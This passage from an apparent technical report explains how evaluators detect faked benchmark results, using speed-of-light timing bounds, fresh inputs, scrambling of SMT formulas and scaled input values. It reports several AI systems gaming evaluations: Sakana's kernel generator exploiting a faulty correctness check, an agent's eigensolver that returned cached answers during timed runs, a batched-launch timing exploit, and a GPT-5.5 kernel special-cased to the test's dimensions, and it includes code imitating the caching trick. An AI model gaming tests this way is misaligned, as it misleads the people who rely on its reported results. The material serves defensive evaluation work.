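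The test doesn't work for some tasks. If the right answer is always zero and the program starts with a buffer of zeros, disabling the kernel doesn't change the output. Li and colleagues refuse to certify any submission for tasks with uninformative references like this. One submission to such a task returned a saved zero without any visible GPU work.

Saved answers cause a different error in each test. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that a model in training learned to save results and look them up by the memory address of the input. In ghost replay, a saved answer makes the outputs identical, so the test flags the submission even if a real kernel computed the answer the first time. When the evaluator disables the library, the test misses the violation because the first run gets the answer from cuBLAS and the second returns the saved copy, so the submission appears not to need cuBLAS.

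Starting a new process for each run clears anything the submission kept in memory. The evaluator also has to stop the submission from saving answers to disk.

### Switching off parts of a model

An evaluator can test whether a submission's answers come from its trained model by replacing the model's weights with random values of the same shape and scale. If the score stays the same, the answers come from somewhere else, such as the surrounding code or an attached file. If the score falls to chance, the weights matter, but they could still contain a table of answers, because randomising them would destroy that too.

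A model with random weights can still do better than guessing. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) studied models pretrained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. Each test keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains a small classifier to make a diagnosis from its outputs. Zare compared one such network, REVE, with a copy whose weights were all random. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

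| Task | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting seizures | 0.793 | 0.691 |
| Telling normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia apart | 0.570 | 0.667 |

A random network can do this well because its outputs still carry information about the recording, and the classifier learns to use it. On the seizure task, the random network kept about two-thirds of the model's lead over guessing. The pretrained weights seem to help on that task, although the data came from only 23 patients. On the dementia task, the pretrained weights made the result worse, so the score is not evidence that the network learned anything useful about dementia from pretraining.

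Removing an auxiliary table can be more revealing. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined a small model that solves grid puzzles. Along with the grids, the model receives a puzzle identifier that selects a row from a learned table. It solved 40% of 400 puzzles with the correct identifiers but none with blank or random ones, even though the grids and weights were the same.

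Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each row may hold a kind of program for its puzzle, which the rest of the network runs. They say the answers haven't leaked in the usual sense, because the evaluation identifiers don't overlap with the training ones. But the result undermines any claim that this version can solve a new puzzle from the grids alone.

They also tested the repeated processing, or recursion, that gives the model its name. The model solved 38.25% of the puzzles after one step and 40.5% after all four, so the recursion adds little once the model is trained, though it may have helped during training.

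A large drop in score after a component is disabled can exaggerate the component's importance, because the rest of the model was trained with it in place. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) gives this warning about its own test of a language model with a built-in lookup module. With the module's output suppressed, the model kept only 29–44% of its score on factual knowledge but 81–93% on reading comprehension. This contrast is good evidence that the module mainly supplies facts, but a model trained without it might have stored more of those facts elsewhere.

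To find out whether a component is necessary, the evaluator has to adjust the rest of the system after removing it. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) did this for programs that look for the shortest route through a set of cities. A neural network in these programs rates each link between two cities, and a search uses the ratings to build a route. With every rating set to zero and the search retuned to choose links by distance, the routes through 500 cities were only 0.66% longer than the reference routes. An entrant could truthfully say that such a program contains a learned model, but a good score would be weak evidence that the model had learned to find short routes.

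## Comparing measured cost with the least the computation could cost

A GPU can do only so many calculations and move only so much data to and from its memory per second. An evaluator can use these two limits to calculate the shortest time a given amount of work could take. If a submission appears to finish sooner, either it didn't do all of that work during the timed run or there is a mistake in the timing or the arithmetic.

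### The speed-of-light bound

GPU engineers call this minimum the *speed of light* for a task. SOL-ExecBench, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues that accepts library calls, computes it for each of its 235 problems:

$$T_{\text{SOL}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{total operations}}{\text{compute throughput}},\ \frac{\text{total bytes}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right)$$

The formula takes the larger of the two times because a GPU can calculate and move data at once.

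A tool called SOLAR derives both totals from the PyTorch reference program:

1. It runs the reference and records each operator, along with the shapes of the tensors that go in and out.
2. It rewrites each operator as a formula over indices. A matrix product becomes $C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}B_{kj}$, and the ranges of $i$, $j$ and $k$ give the number of multiplications and additions. If SOLAR has no formula for an operator, a language model writes one, and the tool compares its results with PyTorch's.
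3. It adds up the operations and bytes and divides them by the GPU's peak rates.

The byte count assumes that one fused kernel does all the steps and keeps intermediate results on the chip. Without this assumption, a legitimate fused kernel could beat the bound. The harness also locks NVIDIA's B200 GPU at 1,500 MHz, because a legitimate kernel could beat the bound if the chip ran faster than the bound assumes.

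One of the problems, taken from a Jamba language model, multiplies two matrices and adds a third. It moves about 126 MB and does 427 operations per byte, or about 54 billion in total. At 8 TB per second, the B200 could move the data in 0.016 milliseconds, but it needs 0.06 milliseconds for the calculations, so the minimum runtime is 0.06 milliseconds.

Lin and colleagues also use the bound for scoring. If $T_k$ is the submission's running time and $T_b$ is that of a baseline program, the score is

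$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k - T_{\text{SOL}}) + (T_b - T_{\text{SOL}})}$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With a bound of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and an impossible time of 20 microseconds would score 2.5. Lin and colleagues treat any time below the bound as a reason to audit both the submission and the bound.

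A large speedup is a much less reliable warning sign. Across the workloads, speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation (0.10) with distance from the bound. Some PyTorch reference programs are so slow that a solution could run ten times as fast and still take more than ten times the minimum time. If the reference is already close to the bound, even a twofold speedup may be impossible.

### One running time at different precisions

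Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends the same check for KernelBench and gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 GPU. Each of the $4096^2$ output entries needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, so the total is $2 \times 4096^3 \approx 1.37 \times 10^{11}$ operations. The example uses BF16, a 16-bit number format. The table also includes two formats that take up 32 bits in memory, using the peak rates from NVIDIA's H100 SXM specifications.

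| Format | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Time to calculate | Time to move the data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 2.05 ms | 0.06 ms | 2.05 ms |
| TF32 | 495 | 0.28 ms | 0.06 ms | 0.28 ms |
| BF16 | 990 | 0.14 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.14 ms |

TF32 is faster than FP32 because it rounds each input to 10 binary digits after the point, instead of 23, before multiplying. NVIDIA advertises about 989 trillion operations per second for TF32, but this applies only to matrices with zeros in a particular pattern. An evaluator who used that figure for ordinary matrices would calculate a minimum running time half the correct value.

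A submission that takes 0.5 milliseconds could not have run in FP32, where the minimum is more than four times as long, but that time would be ordinary in TF32, at 56% of the peak rate.

The size of the errors helps show which format the program used. If the matrices hold standard normal random numbers, a typical output entry has a magnitude of about 64. TF32 rounding adds an error of around 0.02, while FP32 errors are usually below 0.001. A time of 0.5 milliseconds would therefore be much more suspicious with FP32-sized errors than with TF32-sized ones.

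Even FP32 accuracy doesn't require FP32 arithmetic. NVIDIA's newer software can emulate FP32 arithmetic by combining nine BF16 products, which would take about 1.25 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate. So a program could run in less time than the FP32 bound without losing much accuracy.

Lin and colleagues found undeclared changes of precision in 259 SOL-ExecBench submissions (6.4% of the total), making this the benchmark's most frequent exploit. The benchmark allows lower precision inside a kernel if the input and output types match and the results meet tight tolerances. An evaluator with a rule like this should calculate the bound for the fastest format it permits, or the check will flag legitimate programs.

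### Honest programs that beat the bound

The bound applies to the operations in the reference program, and a better algorithm may need fewer. Strassen's method for matrix multiplication, for example, replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven.

SOLAR also uses only tensor shapes, so it can't account for savings that depend on the tensors' values. The diagonal-matrix task in KernelBench shows how large these savings can be. If the reference builds a full 4,096 × 4,096 diagonal matrix and multiplies it by another, counting its operations gives an FP32 bound of 2.05 milliseconds. A kernel that only scales the rows needs to read one matrix and write one, which takes about 0.04 milliseconds, so it would be about 50 times faster than the supposed minimum without cheating. A reviewer should look for shortcuts like this before accusing anyone.

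### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes and improves GPU kernels. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch on common operations. It also published the kernels, so other people could run them.

Users of the social network X soon found that some of the results were wrong. One kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 times was actually roughly three times slower than PyTorch. The correctness check was faulty because a kernel could pass it by reusing the answer left over from the reference program. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited the evaluation code, apologised, and said it would fix the harness and revise its paper.

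A speed-of-light check would probably have flagged the result before the announcement. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds to multiply the matrices in the table, a 150-fold speedup would cut that to 0.02 milliseconds, but just moving the FP32 matrices takes three times as long.

In September 2025, Robert Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI published robust-kbench, a hardened benchmark. It tests kernels under more varied conditions and uses language models to screen out faulty kernels before the full evaluation.

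### Results stored before the clock starts

A single timing of a GPU program is noisy, so harnesses average many runs. SOL-ExecBench does 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs in each of three trials. If every run has the same input, a submission can compute the answer once, store it and return the stored copy during the timed runs. Lin and colleagues found 67 submissions that did this.

A case from July 2026 shows how many checks such a program can pass. GPU MODE, a community that runs GPU programming contests, held one for eigendecomposition, which finds the directions in which a matrix only stretches and by how much. The top entry averaged 1.2 milliseconds, against 7.1 for the runner-up. Twinkle, the AI agent that wrote the entry for its user, explains in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* how the entry worked.

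The harness first checked the submission on copies of the test matrices, outside the timed period. During this check, the submission solved the matrices and stored the answers. During the timed runs, it recognised each matrix by its shape and 256 of its values, and returned the stored answer. The answers were correct, so they also passed the harness's second check, after timing. The agent's best program without stored answers took 29.9 milliseconds.

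This program imitates the trick on an ordinary processor:

```python
import time
import numpy as np
stored = {}
def submission(a):
    key = a.shape, a[::64, ::64].tobytes()    # 256 of the values
    if key not in stored:
        stored[key] = np.linalg.eigh(a)
    return stored[key]
def milliseconds(a):
    a = a.copy()                              # same values, new address
    start = time.perf_counter()
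    submission(a)
    return 1000 * (time.perf_counter() - start)
def new_matrix():
    m = np.random.randn(1000, 1000)
    return m + m.T
a = new_matrix()
submission(a)                                 # the untimed check
print(f"same matrix: {milliseconds(a):.2f} ms")
print(f"new matrix: {milliseconds(new_matrix()):.2f} ms")
```

The first time is normally a small fraction of a millisecond. The second is typically tens or hundreds of milliseconds, because the program has to solve the new matrix.

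The right defence depends on how the submission recognises a repeated input:

| The submission recognises | Defence |
|---|---|
| The input's address in memory | Copy the input to a different address before each call |
| That it has already passed the correctness check | Check it several times, with new random inputs |
| The values in the input | Use new values in every timed call |

Copying alone may not change the address, because PyTorch often reuses memory it has just released. SOL-ExecBench therefore shifts the address by 256 bytes on every run. It also clears the GPU's L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, so that leftover data doesn't speed up the next run. Clearing the cache doesn't affect answers that a submission has stored in the GPU's main memory. Neither clearing the cache nor changing the address would have stopped the eigendecomposition entry.

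Twinkle recommends never timing a submission on an input it has already run on, and never using a timed input twice. Keeping the inputs secret isn't enough if the harness repeats them, because the submission can store the answer during the first timed call and return it in the others. Starting a new process for each call gives stronger protection but takes longer.

An evaluator can also look for signs of caching, such as a first call that is much slower than later ones. This is weak evidence on its own, since honest programs may compile code or allocate memory during the first call. Twinkle's honest solver kept its working memory from one call to the next, which is ordinary good practice. A more informative test, used in the example, is to warm up the program and then compare its speed on old and new inputs of the same shape.

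Storing answers is also good practice in a service that often receives the same question. Twinkle suggests that benchmarks allowing this should report separate times for new and repeated inputs.

### Fifteen calls in one launch

GPU MODE (2026) described a different timing exploit in March. In a contest to multiply groups of matrices, the harness measured the total time for 15 calls and divided it by 15. An agent's submission did the work for all 15 calls in a single kernel launch.

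| Inner dimension of the matrices | One problem, launched separately | All 15 in one launch | Reported time per problem | Apparent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 39.2 μs | 346.0 μs | 23.1 μs | 1.70× |
| 4,096 | 21.3 μs | 127.0 μs | 8.5 μs | 2.52× |
| 1,536 | 18.8 μs | 72.5 μs | 4.8 μs | 3.88× |

Most of the gain came from launching the kernel once instead of 15 times. In separate measurements, the kernel took about 19.5 microseconds even with almost no work to do. For a larger problem, where batching would have saved little, the submission switched back to separate launches. When GPU MODE forced the submission to batch that problem too, 15 times the work took 13.9 times as long.

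A speed-of-light check can't catch this exploit because the GPU did all the work in the measured time, so the average can't fall below a correct bound for one problem. A trace would easily catch it by showing one kernel launch where the evaluator expected at least 15. The harness could also prevent it by waiting for each call to finish before supplying the next input.

The contest was meant to measure the time for separate calls, and the submission's reported time was far too low to be that. The faster program would still be useful to someone who has 15 problems ready at once.

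### MLPerf's test for cached results

MLPerf's TEST04 checks for caching by sending the system the same sample repeatedly and comparing how fast it runs with its speed on varied samples. A system that stores results will be much faster on the repeated sample.

MLPerf's 2025 list of compliance tests requires TEST04 for only three models: ResNet-50 (image classification), Stable Diffusion XL (image generation) and PointPainting (3D object detection). The comparison works best when every sample takes about the same time to process. This may be why the list doesn't require TEST04 for language models, whose running time depends on the length of the text.

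For its benchmark of the language model gpt-oss, MLCommons (2026), the organisation behind MLPerf, introduced two other tests, neither of which checks for stored results. TEST07 uses a set of science questions to check the accuracy of answers given during a speed run. TEST09 requires the average length of the answers to be within 10% of the reference program's, which stops a system from saving time by writing shorter answers.

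Submitters run the compliance tests themselves by putting a file called `audit.config` in the working directory, which makes MLPerf's query generator run a test instead of the normal benchmark. A dishonest submission could check for this file and stop caching when it is there. MLPerf describes the tests as a complement to outside audits, and they are compulsory only in the stricter "closed" division, according to MLCommons' *Submission Rules*.

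*MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) describes a check in which the auditor asks the submitter to damage the model slightly, for example by removing a layer, and rerun the benchmark. A system that actually runs the model should now give bad answers at about the same speed. If the answers are still good, they probably came from storage. If the system becomes much slower, the original speed may have depended on stored results that no longer apply. This check is harder to prepare for than TEST04 because the auditor can choose the change on the day of the audit.

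### Fakes that stay above the bound

Most of the substitutions in this report do the required work, but with the wrong code. For example, a "custom" kernel that calls cuBLAS still performs all the multiplications, so it can't run faster than a correct lower bound allows, and this check won't flag it. The check is useful mainly for catching programs that skip the work, do it before the clock starts, or tamper with the clock.

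Many of those programs will also pass, because legitimate kernels are often much slower than the hardware allows. In SOL-ExecBench, the agents' solutions had a median score of 0.732, with the PyTorch reference as the baseline. A solution with that score has removed only about 63% of the reference's excess time over the bound. If the reference takes ten times the bound, the solution takes about 4.3 times the bound. A fake could run four times as fast as this solution and still look physically possible.

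A limit based on moving data would not have exposed the cached eigendecomposition entry, which averaged 1.2 milliseconds. The contest's largest workload contains 640 matrices of 512 × 512 numbers, and reading them and writing the answers takes at least 0.17 milliseconds on a B200. The other workloads need even less. A limit based on calculation is hard to set, because the least work depends on the matrix. On matrices whose eigenvalues were almost all close to 1 or −1, Twinkle's honest solver took 8.4 milliseconds, while a general method took over 100. The same difficulty applies to the solver for logical formulas, since a formula that looks hard may have a short solution.

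Fakes are also harder to detect on small tasks. Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran in microseconds, so the time taken to launch a kernel could hide the time taken by the computation. It enlarged them so that most would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. This makes real differences in speed easier to see and the bound a stricter test.

For some operations, copying a stored answer takes as long as computing the real one. Applying a simple function to every number in a tensor means reading the tensor once and writing it once, and so does copying a stored result. A submission that copies stored results can therefore run almost at the bound. Scaling Intelligence Lab advises a closer look at any kernel that reaches the bound exactly, since the lab's estimate assumes perfect use of the hardware. But a submitter who knows the bound can make the time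 look normal by adding a short delay before returning the stored answer, at a small loss of speed.

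## Renaming and reordering inputs to defeat recognition

A stored answer is useful only if the program can recognise the question it belongs to. An evaluator can test for stored answers by changing the details that identify a test case without changing the problem. A program that solves the problem should do about as well as before, but one that looks up answers should fail or slow down.

Many kinds of test case have features that an evaluator can change this way:

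| Test case | Change | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Logical formula | Rename the variables and reorder the statements | The same |
| Multiple-choice question | Reorder the options | The same option under a new letter |
| Shortest route through a set of cities | List the cities in another order | The same route with new numbers |
| Symmetric matrix for eigendecomposition | Reorder the rows, and the columns in the same way | The same eigenvalues, with the entries of each eigenvector reordered |

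The last change would probably have caught the cached eigendecomposition entry, which recognised matrices by a sample of their values. None of these changes helps with the code question, because a library call works just as well on renamed inputs.

### Quake III under another name

In 2001, reviewers of graphics cards relied heavily on the frame rate of one game, Quake III Arena. The review site HardOCP suspected that ATI's Radeon 8500 driver gave this game special treatment, so it used a small program to change every "Quake" in the game's executable to "Quack". The renamed game ran about 15% slower on the same machine with the same driver, according to Slashdot's *ATI Drivers Geared For Quake 3?*.

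The renamed game also looked better. The Register's *Don't give a frag about ATI's Quake III driver tweaks* (2001) explains that the driver detected Quake III and reduced the quality of its textures, the images that cover surfaces. Tom's Hardware's *RADEON 8500* traces the change to the driver's handling of MIP maps, which are smaller copies of a texture for distant surfaces. Tom's Hardware found that image quality suffered visibly, but The Register reported that the difference was clear only after enlarging the picture to four times its normal size.

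The Register also defended ATI, pointing out that players often lower the texture quality themselves to get a higher frame rate, and that every buyer got the same driver as the reviewers. This is a fair defence of the frame rate as a measure of how fast the card runs Quake III. But reviewers used it to judge the card in general, and they thought they were comparing cards at the same settings.

By mid-November, ATI had released a new driver. Shimpi (2001), in *ATI's Radeon 8500*, found that the image quality now matched that of NVIDIA's GeForce3 and that the two cards' speeds differed by less than 4%. ATI also said that its other Quake III optimisations now worked in every game built on the same engine. Such optimisations don't depend on the game's name, so they would pass the renaming test.

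### How SMT-COMP scrambles a formula

The solver with stored verdicts from the start of this report has a close real-world counterpart. An *SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver* decides whether any choice of values makes a logical formula, which may include arithmetic, true. It answers `sat` if one does and `unsat` if none does. Programmers use these solvers to check software for errors.

The solvers compete every year in SMT-COMP, which takes its formulas from a public library. The organisers publish all eligible formulas in advance, because solver developers contribute some of them and would otherwise have an advantage. In 2015, the main track used 154,238 formulas, all with known answers, so an entrant could have stored every answer.

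To make this harder, the organisers scramble each formula before they give it to a solver. Here is a small formula in the library's format:

```
; delivery times
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(set-info :status sat)
(declare-fun start () Int)
(declare-fun finish () Int)
(assert (< (+ start 3) finish))
(assert (> start 0))
(check-sat)
```

It asks for two whole numbers such that `start` is positive and `finish` is more than 3 above it. The numbers 1 and 5 work, so the answer is `sat`. A scrambled version might look like this:

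```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-fun x2 () Int)
(declare-fun x1 () Int)
(assert (> x1 0))
(assert (> x2 (+ 3 x1)))
(check-sat)
```

The scrambler that SMT-COMP introduced in 2011 takes seven steps, which Weber, in *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* (2016), describes:

1. It deletes comments and other text with no logical effect, including the `set-info` line, which in this case gives away the answer.
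2. It renames everything `x1`, `x2` and so on, in order of first appearance.
3. It shuffles variables that belong to the same quantifier, such as "for all x and y". The example has none.
4. It shuffles the arguments of operators such as `+`, whose order doesn't matter.
5. It randomly turns `<` into `>` or the reverse, and swaps the two sides to match.
6. It shuffles neighbouring declarations.
7. It shuffles neighbouring assertions.

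The organisers compute the seed for the random choices after the deadline for submitting solvers. Even this tiny formula has 32 scrambled versions: two orders for the declarations, two for the assertions, two for the sum, and two ways to write each inequality. With 20 assertions, there are more than $10^{18}$ orders for the assertions alone, so nobody could store an answer for every version.

### Weber's lookup solver

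Weber, who helped to organise the 2015 competition, showed that a cheat can convert all the versions of a formula into one standard form instead of storing every version. Weber did this by modifying the scrambler to sort wherever the original shuffles and to always write an inequality the same way round. Both versions of the example then contain the assertions `(< 0 x1)` and `(< (+ 3 x1) x2)`, in the same order.

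The "solver" worked in two stages. Before the competition, it could prepare a table:

1. Convert each formula in the library to its standard form.
2. Compute a hash of the result, which is a short code that is practically unique to that text.
3. Store the hash with the known answer.

During the competition, it only had to convert the scrambled formula, compute its hash and look up the answer.

Weber ran this program on all 154,238 formulas from 2015, on the same kind of machine and with the same scrambling as in the competition. It answered every formula correctly, in a total of 7,729 seconds. Weber compared this with the sum of the fastest competitor's time on each formula, which was 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long. There were 482 formulas that no competitor solved within the limit of 2,400 seconds.

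Those 482 failures account for about two-thirds of the competitors' total time. Excluding them, the lookup solver would still have been at least 73 times as fast. It took at most 37 seconds per formula, but it couldn't have solved any new formulas.

The trick depends on the second scrambling step, which always renames the first name in the original file to `x1`, wherever its declaration ends up after the shuffling. The lookup solver can therefore reliably sort by these labels.

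Weber had no reason to think that anyone had cheated this way. Winners gain little except recognition from other researchers. Most of the solvers were open source, and anyone reading the code would have noticed the table, since 154,238 hashes of the kind Weber used take up almost 10 MB.

Evaluators can also use the same method to find duplicates in a test set. Weber found that 30,799 of the library's 196,375 formulas of this type were duplicates of another formula, apart from scrambling. In 119 cases, the library listed a formula's answer as unknown even though it had the answer to an equivalent formula.

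### Permuting the names

Weber proposed an extra step that assigns the names `x1`, `x2` and so on at random. Sorting then no longer produces a standard form, because the same variable may be `x1` in one version and `x7` in another. The extra step made scrambling the whole library 28% slower.

Weber then proved that recognising a formula after this change is as hard as *graph isomorphism*. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same apart from the labels on the points. The proof has two directions:

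- **From formulas to graphs.** Draw a point for every name in the formula and a tree for the structure of every assertion, and connect each tree to the names it uses. Where the order of an operator's arguments matters, label them to record it. Two formulas are scrambled versions of each other exactly when their graphs match.
- **From graphs to formulas.** Turn every point of a graph into a true-or-false variable and every line into the assertion that two variables are equal. Two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their formulas are scrambled versions of each other.

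The second direction shows that a fast method for recognising every scrambled formula would also solve graph isomorphism quickly. It was still an open problem in 2025 whether any algorithm can solve graph isomorphism in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size.

### Recognising permuted formulas in practice

The proof is about the hardest cases, but a cheat only has to recognise the formulas in the library, and most formulas contain many clues besides their names. The program below creates 500 random formulas, scrambles them, and then tries to recognise them. Each formula has 20 variables and 40 statements, each stating that two of the variables differ.

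```python
import random
def number(f):                    # name variables 0, 1, 2... in order
    ids = {}
    return [[ids.setdefault(v, len(ids)) for v in pair] for pair in f]
def scramble(f, permute):
    new = list(range(20))
    if permute:
        random.shuffle(new)
    f = [random.sample([new[a], new[b]], 2) for a, b in number(f)]
    return random.sample(f, len(f))
def by_name(f):
    return str(sorted(sorted(pair) for pair in f))
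def by_count(f):
    names = sum(f, [])
    return str(sorted(sorted(names.count(v) for v in pair) for pair in f))
library = [[random.sample(range(20), 2) for _ in range(40)]
           for _ in range(500)]
for permute, key in ((False, by_name), (True, by_name), (True, by_count)):
    table = {key(number(f)): i for i, f in enumerate(library)}
    found = sum(table.get(key(scramble(f, permute))) == i
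                for i, f in enumerate(library))
    print(permute, key.__name__, found)
```

The first line of output, `False by_name 500`, means that sorting by name recognises all 500 formulas when the scrambler doesn't permute the names. When it does, sorting by name recognises none. The third method replaces each name with the number of times it appears in the formula, and it nearly always recognises all 500 even with permuted names. Two different formulas could have the same counts, so this method doesn't solve graph isomorphism, but such matches rarely happen by chance.

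Real formulas are often just as easy to tell apart. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built to make solvers' running times more predictable. The tool first ignores the names and records only where each assertion repeats one, so `(< (+ x y) (* x z))` becomes `< + @1 @2 * @1 @3`. It sorts the assertions by these patterns, breaks ties by comparing how the names are used elsewhere in the formula, and then assigns new names in order.

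Amrollahi and colleagues made ten versions of each formula by shuffling the assertions and permuting the names. In a sample of 4,461 formulas from the public library, the new tool converted all ten versions to the same text for 87% of the formulas. Weber's method, which relies on predictable names, did so for 12%. The 87% probably overstates how well the tool would do in the competition, because the ten versions didn't include reversed inequalities, which are easy to undo, or swapped arguments, which are harder.

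The tool did badly on formulas with many near-identical assertions. In four of six collections from software-verification projects, it always produced ten different texts from the ten versions of a formula. Those texts still shared 82% to 99% of their lines on average, so a cheat who searched for the closest match instead of an exact one might recognise many of these formulas too.

Permuting the names defeats a simple lookup, but a determined cheat can still get around it. For a stronger check, the evaluator has to change the problem itself by using new numerical values or new test cases.

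### Competition rules in 2026

SMT-COMP still scrambles its formulas. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026) write in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* that solvers must not rely on "previously determined identifying syntactic characteristics" of the formulas, and that the organisers regard any violation as cheating. Weber expected the competition to adopt the name permutation in 2016, but the 2026 rules call the scrambling slight and the scrambler simple without listing its steps.

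Under the rules, every entrant supplies a whole number, and the organisers compute the scrambling seed by adding these numbers to 100 times the opening value of a New York Stock Exchange index on a day after the final deadline. This prevents entrants from predicting the scrambling and organisers from choosing a seed that favours a particular solver.

The 2025 rules, *20th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2025)* (Bobot, Déharbe and colleagues, 2025), have the same ban and scrambling. The 2025 competition drew on that year's library, while the 2026 competition used the previous year's release, partly so that all entrants would have had the same chance to see the formulas. This is fairer to newcomers but gives a cheat more time to prepare a table.

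CASC, the yearly competition for programs that prove theorems automatically, uses weaker scrambling but newer problems. According to Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, the organisers delete comments from each problem, shuffle the formulas, swap the arguments of some logical connectives, and reverse implications and equalities at random. Sutcliffe doesn't mention renaming, so a program could recognise many problems from the names in them.

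| | SMT-COMP 2026 | CASC 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of problems | The public 2025 library | A library release that entrants see only after the competition starts |
| Share of new problems | None are new to entrants | About half or more, if enough suitable ones exist |
| Rule against lookup | No use of features that identify a formula | No stored information about individual problems or their solutions |
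| Source code | Required for solvers built on another team's solver | Required for every ranked system and published afterwards |

CASC's rules offer better protection overall, because a lookup program would have no answers for the new problems and anyone can read the published code. However, Sutcliffe acknowledges that the organisers trust entrants to submit source code that matches the program they run.

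CASC allows machine learning if the result applies beyond individual problems. One entrant, Drodi, includes data from earlier successful proofs. According to its developer, the data describe general properties of functions and predicates, such as how many arguments they take, but not the specific functions and predicates. Renaming would therefore not affect this part of the program.

### When honest solvers are sensitive too

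Reordering the input can also change a genuine solver's performance. SMT solvers search through possible values and often break ties between choices by taking whichever comes first in the file, so a new order can make the search far longer or far shorter. When Amrollahi and colleagues interviewed users of these solvers, this instability was the second most common of more than 100 complaints.

In 2025, CASC left the problems in one division unmodified so that programs could use the problems' natural structure, according to CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition*.

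A single formula that takes longer to solve after scrambling is therefore poor evidence of cheating, but totals over many formulas vary much less. Amrollahi and colleagues ran two widely used solvers, cvc5 and Z3, on ten versions each of thousands of formulas. They totaled the running times for each group of formulas, counting 120 seconds for any formula not solved within 60. In most groups, the typical deviation between versions was less than 1% of the total. The largest was 7.4%, for Z3 on one software-verification collection.

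But order can also have a consistent effect on a whole group of problems. On one group of arithmetic formulas, Z3's total time was 21,532 seconds with randomly shuffled versions and 11,346 seconds with the new tool's output, while cvc5's total hardly changed. The versions were logically the same, so the order and names must have caused the difference. If a public library happened to use an order that suited Z3, scrambling the problems could slow Z3 down and make it look as if it had been cheating.

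Language models can also be sensitive to renaming because they read names as words. Changing `monthly_payment` to `x7` removes information about the problem, so a model that solves fewer problems after this change may have lost useful information rather than a stored answer. The small grid-puzzle model in an earlier section is an extreme case, since it solved nothing without the right puzzle identifiers.

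### Comparing the drop with honest systems

The remedy is to scramble the same test cases for several systems that the evaluator already trusts, and to see how much worse they do. If the submission solves $a_0$ of the original problems and $a_1$ of the scrambled ones, and $m$ honest systems solve $h_{j,0}$ and $h_{j,1}$, the excess drop is

$$E = (a_0 - a_1) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h_{j,0} - h_{j,1})$$

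These invented results are for 500 problems, with the scrambled scores averaged over ten seeds:

| System | Solved, original | Solved, scrambled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | 480 | 310 | 170 |
| Honest solver A | 412 | 405 | 7 |
| Honest solver B | 396 | 398 | −2 |
| Honest solver C | 430 | 420 | 10 |

The honest solvers lose 5 problems on average, so the excess drop is 165. No honest solver comes close to that, and the evaluator has good reason to search the submission for a table of answers. An excess of 15 would be much harder to interpret, because the submission's developers might just have tuned it on the public library, so it helps to include at least one honest system that was tuned on the same problems. The Z3 result is another reason to use several systems, since an evaluator who tested only cvc5 would not have seen that order could matter so much.

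Running times also need to be compared before and after scrambling, because a submission can look up the formulas it recognises and pass the rest to a real solver. Scrambling then slows it down but may hardly affect its score, much as the renamed Quake III still ran, but more slowly.

If the submission does much worse, the evaluator can change one feature at a time to find which one the submission depends on. For a language model, the evaluator can also compare a renaming that keeps the meaning, such as `price` to `cost`, with one that removes it, such as `price` to `x7`. A model that does worse only with `x7` was probably using the meaning of the names. If it does just as badly with `cost`, it has probably memorised the original wording.

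## Changing input values and testing on fresh instances

Scrambling keeps the problem the same, so a program that undoes the scrambling can still use its stored answer. Changing the values in a problem usually changes the right answer, and can expose fakes that scrambling would miss, including those that stored nothing.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fake among the kernels that GPT-5.5 wrote for KernelBench. The task was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. KernelBench fills the test tensor with random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is the same as the input. If the tensor had the test's dimensions, 4,096 × 393,216, GPT-5.5's program returned it unchanged, 374 times as fast as PyTorch. For any other size, it ran a genuine kernel.

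A single test with negative numbers would have caught this program. KernelBench draws new numbers for each test, but always from the same range, so running more of its tests would not have helped.

### Four versions of each input

Zhang and colleagues therefore check every kernel on four versions of the input, which they make by multiplying the original numbers by a constant:

| Multiplier | What it can expose |
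|---|---|
| 1 | Errors on the original values |
| 3 | Shortcuts that need small numbers, overflow, and rounding errors that grow with the values |
| 0.01 | Underflow, and mistakes with the small constants that prevent division by zero |
| −1 | Code that assumes positive numbers |

Whole-number inputs stay as they are. Zeros also stay zero, so a triangular matrix keeps its pattern.

This program tests three wrong implementations, each of which is correct on the original range:

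```python
import numpy as np
def relu(x): return np.maximum(x, 0)
def hardtanh(x): return np.clip(x, -1, 1)
def rms_norm(x): return x / np.sqrt(np.mean(x**2) + 1e-5)
def unchanged(x): return x
def no_constant(x): return x / np.sqrt(np.mean(x**2))
x = np.random.rand(1000)
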